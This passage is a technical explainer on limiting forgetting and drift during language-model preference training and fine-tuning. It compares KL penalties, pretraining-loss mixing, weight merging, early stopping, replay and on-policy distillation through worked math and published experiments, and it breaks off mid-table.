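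The method also improved two public chat models with about seven billion parameters each. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
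| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

All eight changes are improvements, though most are small. The table doesn't include the models' scores before preference training, so it can't show what share of the alignment tax the method removed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

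More flexible merging can also fail. AdaMerging, an earlier method, learns a separate merging ratio for each layer from data on a chosen task. When Lin and colleagues gave it reading-comprehension data, it did poorly on common sense. If a developer tunes a merge on particular benchmarks, the model can therefore lose abilities they don't cover, even though the averaging itself uses no prompts.

### Merging during training

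Some methods merge repeatedly while the model is still learning. They usually keep an exponential moving average of the weights, a second copy $\bar\theta$ that follows the policy slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\bar\theta + \mu\,\theta$$

With μ = 0.01, the starting weights' share of this average halves about every 69 updates and falls below 1% within 500 updates. A moving average therefore smooths recent training but soon stops holding the policy near its starting point, unless something restores the starting weights.

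Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, periodically replaces the policy with its moving average, then resets the moving average to the starting model. In the original experiments, this gave higher reward with less drift for the same number of steps. The experiments used a small translation benchmark, a film-review sentiment task and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. Lin and colleagues compared a moving-average method based on this work with averaging once after training, and found that the moving-average method had a worse trade-off.

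*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) uses periodic resets mainly to keep a network able to learn when it trains on the same data many times, rather than to anchor it. According to the paper, a large KL penalty restricts the model so much that it underfits or stops improving early, while resets let it continue learning.

The most elaborate use of merging comes from Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts with a KL penalty, merging at three points:

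1. During each reinforcement learning run, the reference policy for the KL penalty is a moving average of the policy instead of a frozen copy of the SFT model.
2. Two runs start from the same weights but see the prompts in different orders. The method then combines their final weights.
3. It interpolates from this combination back toward the weights from which both runs started.

The result becomes the starting point for another iteration, usually with 30% of the weight on the newly trained model.

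The moving reference policy lets training go further. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Only differences between these scores matter. With β = 0, reward rose quickly, but the KL from the SFT model reached 200 in about 1,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues attribute much of the gain to exploiting the reward model. A moving reference avoided both the early plateau and the sudden drift. It limits how fast the policy moves more than how far, so WARP uses its third step to move back toward the old weights.

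For the second step, WARP found that the changes from the two runs were nearly perpendicular in weight space. Averaging two perpendicular changes of equal length gives a change only 0.71 times as long as either one, which pulls the model toward its starting point. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which rotates between the two directions and keeps the length the same. This gave higher reward than ordinary averaging, with a slightly higher KL.

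Interpolating back toward the starting weights then lowered KL proportionally more than reward. The square-root relation that Bai and colleagues found predicts this. But it also describes the checkpoints of a single run, so it can't explain why the merged models had higher reward at a given KL than any checkpoint did. Combining separate runs probably contributed, because each run includes some accidental changes that averaging reduces. Merging up to five runs improved the trade-off further.

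Ramé and colleagues also tried a geometric formula for choosing the final ratio,

$$\frac{2\cos\Omega}{1+\cos\Omega}$$

where Ω is the angle between the changes from the two runs. It failed, because at a right angle the formula gives a weight of 0 to the new model and would undo all of the training.

In side-by-side comparisons against Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, a score of 0 means that raters had no overall preference. A single run with a moving reference scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one iteration and 0.18 after three, but two more iterations brought no further gain. After three iterations, it also beat Google's own Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six benchmarks tested, without worked examples in the prompt:

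| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult questions) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

These results show that repeated merging can produce a strong model. They are weaker evidence that it prevents forgetting, because Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate release, not the model WARP started from. Ramé and colleagues use KL from the SFT model as a proxy for the loss of pretrained knowledge, but a low KL on conversation prompts does not show that the model can still translate.

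WARP also lacks the low compute requirement that makes merging after training attractive. Each of its first three iterations used two training runs, which lasted 9,000 steps in the first iteration and 7,000 in the second and third. The total was 46,000 steps, about five times as many as in a single 9,000-step run, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

Merging can also address reward overoptimization. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to make the reward harder to exploit. This changes what the policy learns to maximize but adds no limit on how far the policy moves.

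### Mixing outputs instead of weights

Developers can get a similar adjustable compromise by running the old and new models together and combining their outputs. The advantage is a clearer link to the KL penalty. If training with coefficient β reached its optimum, $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*(y)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$$

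The right-hand side is the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. In the earlier example with one good and one bad response, training at β = 0.5 raised the good response's probability from 0.10 to 0.45. Mixing at λ = 0.25 lowers it to 0.15, the value that training at β = 2 would give.

It isn't practical to compute this for every possible response, so *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies the formula one token at a time. If $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\theta$ are the two models' scores for the possible next tokens, the mixture draws the next token from

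$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda h_\theta + (1-\lambda) h_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. This only approximates the result of retraining, because adjusting each token separately is not the same as adjusting the probability of a whole response. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also uses λ to adjust the strength of alignment after training.

Mixing two models' outputs doesn't require their weights to lie in the same low-loss region, so it avoids the failure that occurs when the weights of unrelated networks are averaged. The old model also influences the answer on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in preference training. But both models have to run for every token, whereas averaging their weights leaves only one model to run.

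## One worked example with all four anchors

We can compare all four anchors by hand using a model with two weights. Training starts at (0, 0), and the new objective has its optimum at (1, 1). Changing the first weight (direction A) strongly affects how well the model predicts pretraining text but hardly affects its responses to the training prompts. The reverse is true of the second weight (direction B).

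Suppose training has moved the model by $a$ in direction A and by $b$ in direction B. Near the start, three quadratics describe the result:

$$\text{new-task loss} = \tfrac12 h\big[(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2\big]$$

$$\text{old-task damage} = \tfrac12\big(p_A a^2 + p_B b^2\big), \qquad \text{KL on training prompts} = \tfrac12\big(f_A a^2 + f_B b^2\big)$$

New-task loss is the reward still to be gained, and old-task damage is the rise in loss on pretraining text. The constants are curvatures, which set how steeply each quantity rises with distance. Here $h = 1$ in both directions, $p = (10, 0.1)$ and $f = (0.1, 10)$. These values are arbitrary, except that $p$ and $f$ are deliberately lopsided.

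The formula for old-task damage has no linear term because we assume the starting weights are at a minimum of the pretraining loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) use the same approximation for fine-tuning pretrained language models, because long pretraining leaves the gradient small.

### Fisher information: the local form of KL

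KL needs no such assumption. It is zero when the model hasn't moved and can never be negative, so its slope at the start is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic. For a small change $d$ in the weights,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+d} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

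where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that forward KL has the same quadratic term, which is why the two directions of KL nearly agree while drift is small.

If the weight in the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely responses is the log-odds between them, the Fisher information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lowering one response's probability to 0.25 changes the log-odds by 1.10, so the formula gives 0.15 nats, close to the exact values of 0.13 (reverse) and 0.14 (forward). At a probability of 0.01, the formula gives 2.64 nats, but the exact values are 0.64 and 1.61, so the approximation is no longer useful. The square-root relation that Bai and colleagues found suggests that most RLHF training stays in the range where the approximation holds.

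The average over $x$ in the formula for $F$ matters most here, because the developer chooses those inputs. Averaging over the training prompts gives $f$. Averaging over pretraining text gives approximately $p$, if the model's predictions match the text well. The same two weights therefore have two different Fisher matrices, and a KL penalty on the training prompts uses only $f$.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a limit on KL into a limit on how far one update can move the weights. In a single direction with Fisher information $f$, a KL of $K$ allows a move of about $\sqrt{2K/f}$. In the two-weight model, 0.05 nats allows a move of 1 in direction A but only 0.1 in direction B. The old-task damage is 5 for the move in A and 0.0005 for the move in B.

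### Where each anchor leaves the model

With pretraining loss mixed in, training in direction A minimizes $\tfrac12 h(1-a)^2 + \tfrac12\gamma p_A a^2$. Setting the slope to zero gives $h(1-a) = \gamma p_A a$, so $a = h/(h+\gamma p_A)$. The KL penalty has the same form, with β and $f$ in place of γ and $p$. Under early stopping, gradient descent with very small steps moves at a speed of $h$ times the remaining distance, which therefore shrinks as $e^{-ht}$. Merging takes a fraction α of the full move. The share of the way travelled in each direction is then:

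- $h/(h+\gamma p)$ with pretraining loss
- $h/(h+\beta f)$ with a KL penalty
- $1-e^{-ht}$ with early stopping
- $\alpha$ with merging

In the table, γ and β are both 1, and the stopping time and α are set to give the same new-task loss.

| Anchor | Position (A, B) | New-task loss | Old-task damage | KL on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Pretraining loss, γ = 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 4.13 |
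| KL penalty, β = 1 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.42 | 4.13 | 0.08 |
| Early stopping, t = 0.44 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Merging, α = 0.35 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

All four anchors sacrifice the same amount of performance on the new task, but the KL penalty does 50 times as much damage as the pretraining loss. It allows almost no movement along direction B, where movement would have been nearly harmless, but allows movement along direction A. The model with the lowest KL on the training prompts is the most damaged of the four.

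A large enough β protects direction A. Reducing the damage to 0.08 requires a β of about 68, which lowers the new-task loss only from 1 to 0.88. That is 12% of the possible improvement, compared with 58% with the pretraining loss. Merging at α = 0.13 does the same damage and keeps 24% of the improvement.

The pretraining loss does best partly because it limits the same quantity that measures damage. No other point with a new-task loss of 0.42 has less damage. If the developer cares about an ability that the sampled documents don't exercise, $p$ is not the relevant curvature, and the pretraining term can fail in the same way the KL penalty does here.

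### Early stopping, merging and uniform penalties

Early stopping and merging end at the same point because $h$ is the same in both directions. Adding a uniform penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss also leads to that point when λ = 1.83. For linear models trained on squared error, this penalty gives ridge regression, which statisticians have long compared with early stopping.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that stopping at time $t$ gives exactly the solution of a penalized problem. The penalty in each direction has the strength

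$$\frac{h}{e^{ht}-1}$$

At $t = 1$, the implied penalty is 0.58 where $h = 1$ and 0.95 where $h = 0.1$. Early stopping therefore penalizes movement more in directions where the new objective is flatter. It only approximately matches a uniform penalty when $h$ varies, but Ali and colleagues prove that with λ = 1/$t$, its error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that the implied penalty can be negative at large learning rates, because steps that are too large overshoot the optimum.

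The match also holds over a sequence of tasks, at least in theory. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) proves that early stopping with a well-chosen step size comes close to the best uniform penalty when there are many tasks. The step size has to shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of tasks. By this rule, a developer who tuned it on 10 tasks would use about 3% of that value for 1,000.

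A uniform penalty cannot treat A and B differently. If $p$ were (100, 0.01) instead of (10, 0.1), using the pretraining loss at γ = 1 would cause damage of 0.01, while merging at the same new-task loss would cause 4.50. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves a related result for two regression tasks that each carry information mainly about a different direction. Even at its best strength, the uniform penalty's error can be any number of times larger than that of a penalty weighted by direction.

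Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, saw this contrast in a real network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. They replaced it with

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

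where $\theta_A^*$ holds the weights after the first task and $F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$ on that task's data. With this penalty, elastic weight consolidation, the network learned both. In the two-weight model, a Fisher-weighted penalty computed on pretraining text would give the same result as the pretraining loss, without replaying any text during training.

The same weighting can improve merging. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) averages the two models' values for each weight in proportion to their Fisher information. If this is $p$ for the old model and $h$ for the new one, the merged model is $h/(h+p)$ of the way from the old model to the new one, the same result as the pretraining loss at γ = 1. But if the developer computes the old model's Fisher information on the training prompts, merging gives the same result as the KL penalty, with damage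 of 4.13, which is much worse than plain averaging.

*Rewarded soups* (2023), which merges models trained on different rewards, derives the same per-direction ratio and proves that a single α loses nothing when the two objectives have equal curvatures. In this example, the curvatures are far from equal, and merging can lower the sum of new-task loss and old-task damage only to 0.83, at α = 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the pretraining-loss anchor.

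Finding the right penalty weights is the hard part for a large model. A full Fisher matrix for 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that estimating and storing one takes too much compute and memory at this scale. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. When they tested it on a network trained to play an Atari game, changing weights that the diagonal marked as irrelevant still lowered the score.

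### Where the example misleads

The example exaggerates the gap between the two penalties, because a direction that hardly affects responses to the training prompts also hardly affects reward. *AWPO* (2025) writes the reward gradient as the square root of the Fisher matrix times a correlation with reward, so the gradient in a direction cannot exceed $\sqrt{f}$ times the standard deviation of the reward. The model above has a starting gradient of 1 in direction A, where $\sqrt{f}$ is 0.32, so the standard deviation would have to be at least 3.2.

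With a standard deviation of 1, the gradient in direction A could be at most 0.32. Moving the optimum to (0.32, 1) keeps the gradient within that limit and reduces the damage from 5.05 to 0.55 without an anchor, and from 4.13 to 0.41 with the KL penalty at β = 1. The penalty then prevents only a quarter of the damage. Adam may weaken the protection from small gradients, since it rescales each weight's gradient and can turn a small but steady one into a full-sized step.

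There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning avoids the sensitive directions. Zhu and colleagues compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with at most 19% for SFT. Rounding in 16-bit storage hid many small changes, however. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were less likely than chance to be "principal" weights, which are the largest ones in a simplified version of each weight matrix. Models trained with DPO showed a similar pattern. But the comparison used principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature and did not measure curvature on pretraining text.

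**Overlap between the prompts and the text.** If $p$ and $f$ were equal, the two penalties would coincide. The result for the KL penalty depends entirely on which directions the prompts exercise:

| Fisher information on the prompts (A, B) | Old-task damage at a new-task loss of 0.42 |
|---|---|
| (10, 0.1), as on pretraining text | 0.08 |
| Equal in both directions | 0.63 |
| (0.1, 10) | 4.13 |

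Real language models probably fall between the extremes. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled only a few pixels, the two tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When they shuffled most of the pixels, the overlap shrank in the early layers but remained near the output. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested a KL penalty and a next-token loss on the same replayed data, and the two prevented nearly the same amount of forgetting, as the model in this example predicts.

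The penalties also add up when developers use both, so the share travelled becomes $h/(h+\gamma p+\beta f)$. At γ = β = 1, the model moves only 0.09 in each direction. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) got its best results from using both, even though this example makes the combination look pointless.

**Merging against early stopping.** The two anchors differ in this model only if $h$ varies by direction, and then either can do less damage than the other. Suppose $h$ is 0.1 in direction A and 1 in direction B. Stopping at $t = 1$ does damage of 0.07, and merging at the same new-task loss does 1.56. If the values of $h$ are swapped, early stopping does 2.00 and merging still does 1.56. Merging therefore does less damage when the new objective is steepest in the direction that matters most for pretraining text. Without measurements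 of those curvatures, the model doesn't explain why averaging beat early stopping in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It also can't reproduce the result from Wortsman and colleagues, whose merged image classifier beat the original model on the related test sets, because any movement away from the start does damage in the model.

**A start that is no longer a minimum.** Preference training usually begins after SFT, which has already moved the model away from its best predictions of pretraining text. Suppose SFT moved it by 0.2 in direction A, so that the pretraining loss is now lowest at −0.2. Mixing in that loss at γ = 1 then gives

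$$a = \frac{h + \gamma p_A\,(-0.2)}{h + \gamma p_A} = \frac{1-2}{11} \approx -0.09$$

The model moves backward past its starting point, even though the new objective pulls it forward. Any SFT shift of more than 0.1 in this direction would have the same effect. Moving backward would repair part of any damage SFT had done to translation, but could also undo part of what SFT was meant to teach.

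## Whether a KL penalty can replace pretraining data

In the two-weight example, the KL penalty did badly because the training prompts barely exercised the direction that mattered for pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues argued from an experiment that something similar happens in a real model:

1. Plain PPO, with no pretraining data (γ = 0), lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP.
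2. They raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference policy. Neither score fully recovered, and reward on held-out prompts fell significantly.
3. A γ of 20 or more brought both scores back at little cost in reward.
4. They concluded that the pretraining data itself is "critical" to keeping the pretrained model's abilities.

Using GPT-3 as the reference answers the objection that the penalty merely preserved the losses from SFT. The results were similar when the reference was the model that PPO started from.

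### What the β sweep can show

The sweep used one small model, and the pretraining term did not fully restore benchmark scores at that size either. In the published results for 1.3 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 25.43 on DROP, PPO 21.61 and PPO-ptx 23.89, so the term recovered about 60% of the points that PPO lost. Without examples, it recovered almost nothing on either dataset, so full recovery is a demanding standard for the KL penalty.

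A bigger limitation is that training measured the KL only on responses to customer prompts. Raising β from 0.02 to 2 penalizes a given change to those responses 100 times as heavily, but it adds no new kinds of prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a supplied passage, and only 2.6% of the prompts that labelers categorized were of this type. The sweep is good evidence that a stronger penalty on customer prompts was not enough, but it provides little evidence about a KL penalty on pretraining text, which Ouyang and colleagues did not report trying.

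The two anchors also used different amounts of data. Each update estimated the KL penalty from 64 sampled responses, while the pretraining term added 512 documents. Some of PPO-ptx's advantage may have come from training on this extra data, regardless of which loss was used. A fairer control would have penalized divergence from GPT-3 on the same documents.

Finally, some of the damage may have happened before PPO began. Ouyang and colleagues' separately trained SFT model of this size scored 46.62 on SQuADv2 with worked examples, compared with 58.86 for GPT-3 and 48.11 for PPO. PPO's actual starting model was trained partly on pretraining text, so it had probably lost less. But if it had lost a substantial amount, the KL penalty would have had to reverse that loss as well as prevent further loss, using only customer prompts.

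Alibaba's Qwen team reported a different result in 2023, after training their chat models using PPO with β = 0.04. With their particular reward model, the KL penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, including tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They still added pretraining gradients, which needed far more pretraining data than PPO data to be effective. Setting the coefficient on these gradients too high seriously impeded alignment, and setting it too low barely reduced the tax.

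This conflicts with OpenAI's result on SQuADv2. The conflict is less clear on DROP, because that benchmark requires counting and arithmetic. The Qwen team used about 6,600 tags to select varied prompts for their reward model. If their PPO prompts were similarly varied, the KL penalty would have covered more abilities than it did on OpenAI's customer requests. However, the team did not report scores with and without each anchor, so their account is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The two teams agree that pretraining gradients take a lot of data.

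### Separating the inputs from the target

The dispute mixes two choices that a developer has to make: which inputs to use for measuring how much the policy changes during training, and what target the policy should match on those inputs.

| Inputs | Target: the old model's predictions | Target: the text itself |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-training prompts | KL penalty | Likelihood term on preferred responses |
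| Pretraining-like text | KL to the old model on that text | Pretraining-loss mixing |

OpenAI's experiment compared the KL penalty with pretraining-loss mixing, which changed both the inputs and the target. It therefore can't show which change mattered. KL to the old model on pretraining-like text changes only the inputs. For documents $d$ from a corpus $D$, this anchor adds the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid d_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid d_{<t})\big)$$

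where $d_{<t}$ is the document up to token $t$. A frozen copy of the old model and the policy both predict each next token, and the loss grows as their predictions diverge. The documents only supply contexts, so it doesn't matter which token actually comes next. Askell and colleagues used a loss of this kind to train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights.

The two targets differ most when the corpus is not the one the model learned from. Suppose the old model gives a certain word a probability of 0.6 after some phrase, but the word follows that phrase 90% of the time in a substitute corpus. If $q$ is the policy's probability for the word, the slopes of the two losses with respect to its log-odds are

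$$\text{next-token loss: } q - 0.9, \qquad \text{KL to the old model: } q - 0.6$$

Training starts at $q = 0.6$, where the KL loss has no effect but the next-token loss immediately pushes the policy toward the new corpus. If the next-token loss used the original pretraining data instead, and the model had learned that data well, the word would follow the phrase about 60% of the time and the two losses would nearly agree.

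The two losses also have the same expected gradient when the old model generates the text, because the expected next-token loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the source of the text to the policy.

The next-token loss is noisier, however. At $q = 0.6$ the policy should not change, but each sampled token pushes the log-odds up by 0.4 if it is the word in question and down by 0.6 if it isn't. These pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging over 100 such tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.049. Comparing the full distributions instead gives a push of exactly zero every time.

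### KL to the old model on pretraining-like text

A New York University team tested this anchor in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They compared several methods, stopping each run when validation loss began to rise:

- Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the web text.
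- LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more.
- KL to the old model caused the least forgetting, both on real web text and on text the old model had written.
- Next-token loss on the same kinds of text came close behind.

Here the real text came from the model's own pretraining corpus, so the two targets should be nearly the same. The team separated them in a second experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they used pretraining text from another model, OLMo 3, instead. They also had Llama write its own replay text by prompting it with only the marker that opens a document. Although Llama had been instruction-tuned, it produced text resembling web pages, scientific abstracts and code.

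They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Penalizing KL divergence from the old model nearly eliminated forgetting, whether the penalty was computed on text from OLMo's corpus or on text generated by Llama. Training with next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no anchor.

This comparison is the strongest evidence that the training target matters separately from the inputs. Both runs used the same substitute text, but the next-token loss also trained the model to predict that text. For a developer without the original pretraining data, a KL penalty toward the old model looks like the safer choice. Most of the team's other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so this result needs testing at larger scales.

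The team also found a limit that no choice of inputs or target can remove. Earlier estimates put a language model's storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with six million parameters can hold at most about three megabytes. The team pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by losing some of its English.

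With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models sometimes failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. This matters for small public models because developers have trained some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. An anchor can direct learning toward weights that the old abilities don't depend on, but a model near its capacity has few such weights.

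Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point, after which halving it doubled the number of updates without further benefit. Mixing replay text into each batch let the team use a high learning rate and reach the target sooner, with little forgetting. Replay can therefore save computation even though each batch contains extra text.

### When the task's own prompts are enough

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* points the other way on inputs. Researchers at IBM and the Mila institute in Montreal used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 chat models on five writing tasks, including headlines and simplified text. Each task had only 1,000 training examples. They tested two anchors separately and together:

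- A reverse KL penalty, measured only on the training task's prompts.
- Next-token loss on OpenWebText, a public web corpus. They called this approximate replay, because the models' actual pretraining data isn't available.

The table shows how many points the models lost on average across six general benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following. The last column shows the average improvement on the new tasks, where scores measured similarity to reference answers and started at about 81. Replay used one web passage per training example.

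| Anchor | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Average loss | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL, β = 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL, β = 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and KL, β = 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
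| Replay and KL, β = 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A KL penalty on narrow prompts can protect other abilities. Applied to prompts for headlines and simple paraphrases, a penalty with β = 0.01 cut the average drop in scores on tests of knowledge and coding from 15.4 points to 1.2, without using any pretraining-like text.

The protection reduced learning, though, as theory predicts for a penalty that restricts useful and harmful changes alike. Among the anchors that left the new-task gain roughly unchanged, the loss was 5.4 points with replay, 8.4 with the weak KL penalty, and 2.8 with both. Adding more replay helped little, with losses of 4.6 points at three passages per example and 4.9 at seven. Replay also doubled the computation at one passage per example. With LoRA, a KL penalty needs little extra memory, because one stored copy of the base model can serve as both the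 reference and the basis of the policy.

One likely reason the penalty on task prompts worked here when OpenAI's didn't is that the models lost different things. After training on short outputs, a model may answer every request too briefly, which would hurt its coding and instruction-following scores even if its knowledge were intact. This habit also shows up on the training prompts, where the KL penalty can limit it. OpenAI's models got worse at reading comprehension even with worked examples in the prompt, so a change of habit explains those losses less fully. Another possible reason is that LoRA confines changes to directions that many tasks share.

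Next-token loss on a substitute corpus cut forgetting by about two thirds in IBM's experiments but increased it in New York University's Verilog experiment. This may be because fine-tuning alone would have caused more forgetting in IBM's experiments. If fine-tuning alone would lower a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, a loss that pulls it toward 0.9 could help, but if fine-tuning would leave it near 0.6, the same pull would be harmful. The tasks, corpora and training methods also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments whether this explanation is right.

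The teams disagree about self-generated text as well. The IBM researchers tried it but found the samples too similar to one another to make a meaningful difference. Llama's samples may have varied because of how the New York team prompted it, and other chat models may not respond to an opening marker the same way.

Results also conflict on model size. In the New York experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. In IBM's, the larger Qwen models forgot more, and the 14-billion-parameter model ended up performing worse than the original 1.5-billion-parameter one. Spare capacity makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but the ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term that makes the model use that capacity.

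### Repairing a model with its earlier checkpoint

Developers can also minimize KL divergence from the old model after fine-tuning has damaged the new one. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes turning Qwen3-8B into an assistant that knows the company's internal documents. Training on those documents taught the model new facts but made it much worse at following instructions.

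The team first tried mixing in chat data. They took prompts from a broad chat dataset and had the original Qwen3-8B write the responses, so the next-token loss on this data was, on average, a forward KL to the old model. Making chat at least 30% of the mix preserved most of the instruction-following, but no proportion preserved all of it. They then took the model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat and repaired it by on-policy distillation:

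1. The fine-tuned model writes responses to the chat prompts.
2. The original Qwen3-8B computes the probability of each token in those responses.
3. Training penalizes each token by the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's.

This amounts to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and no other reward.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Instruction-following (IF-eval) |
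|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction-following, and the model's score on company documents also rose. But the distilled model had already trained on the mixed data and then received a further stage of training, so this wasn't a fair comparison between distillation and mixing. The results show that distillation works well as a repair after mixing, but they don't show that it could replace mixing.

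In a separate test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on its own samples. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though the average gradient should be zero at the start. They suggest that random differences between batches shift the model slightly, so the fixed samples no longer match what it would generate.

On-policy distillation avoids this source of noise. If the old and new models both give a word a probability of 0.6, the log-ratio is zero whichever token the model samples, so nothing pushes the probability away from 0.6. If the new model has drifted to 0.7, it gets a penalty of 0.15 for writing the word and a bonus of 0.29 for writing something else, which pushes the probability back down.

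On-policy distillation works only if the prompts exercise the missing ability and the model still sometimes produces the right kind of response. Chat prompts were a good choice for instruction-following. A developer who didn't know that the model's French had deteriorated would have no reason to include French prompts, but a random sample of pretraining text might include French anyway.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares this repair with the training of the Chinese model GLM-5, where the same problem arose between successive stages of reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore find earlier checkpoints useful even when no stage trains the model on new documents.

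### Tests within reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence above comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text it might never have written. In on-policy preference training, the model learns from its own responses, so it may need to change less. The losses in the IBM table therefore poorly predict how large the losses from preference training will be. The distinction between inputs and targets still applies, because developers can add any of these anchors to a reward objective.

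Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, compared a KL penalty with data mixing during reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. They pretrained their own model with 0.76 billion parameters, ending with a "midtraining" phase on curated web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own correct answers, while a small share of the training tokens came from more text of the kinds used in midtraining.

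| Share of midtraining text during RL | Mathematics | Coding | MMLU | SciQ (science questions) | Loss on held-out midtraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 16.5% | 37.0% | 51.0% | 1.435 |
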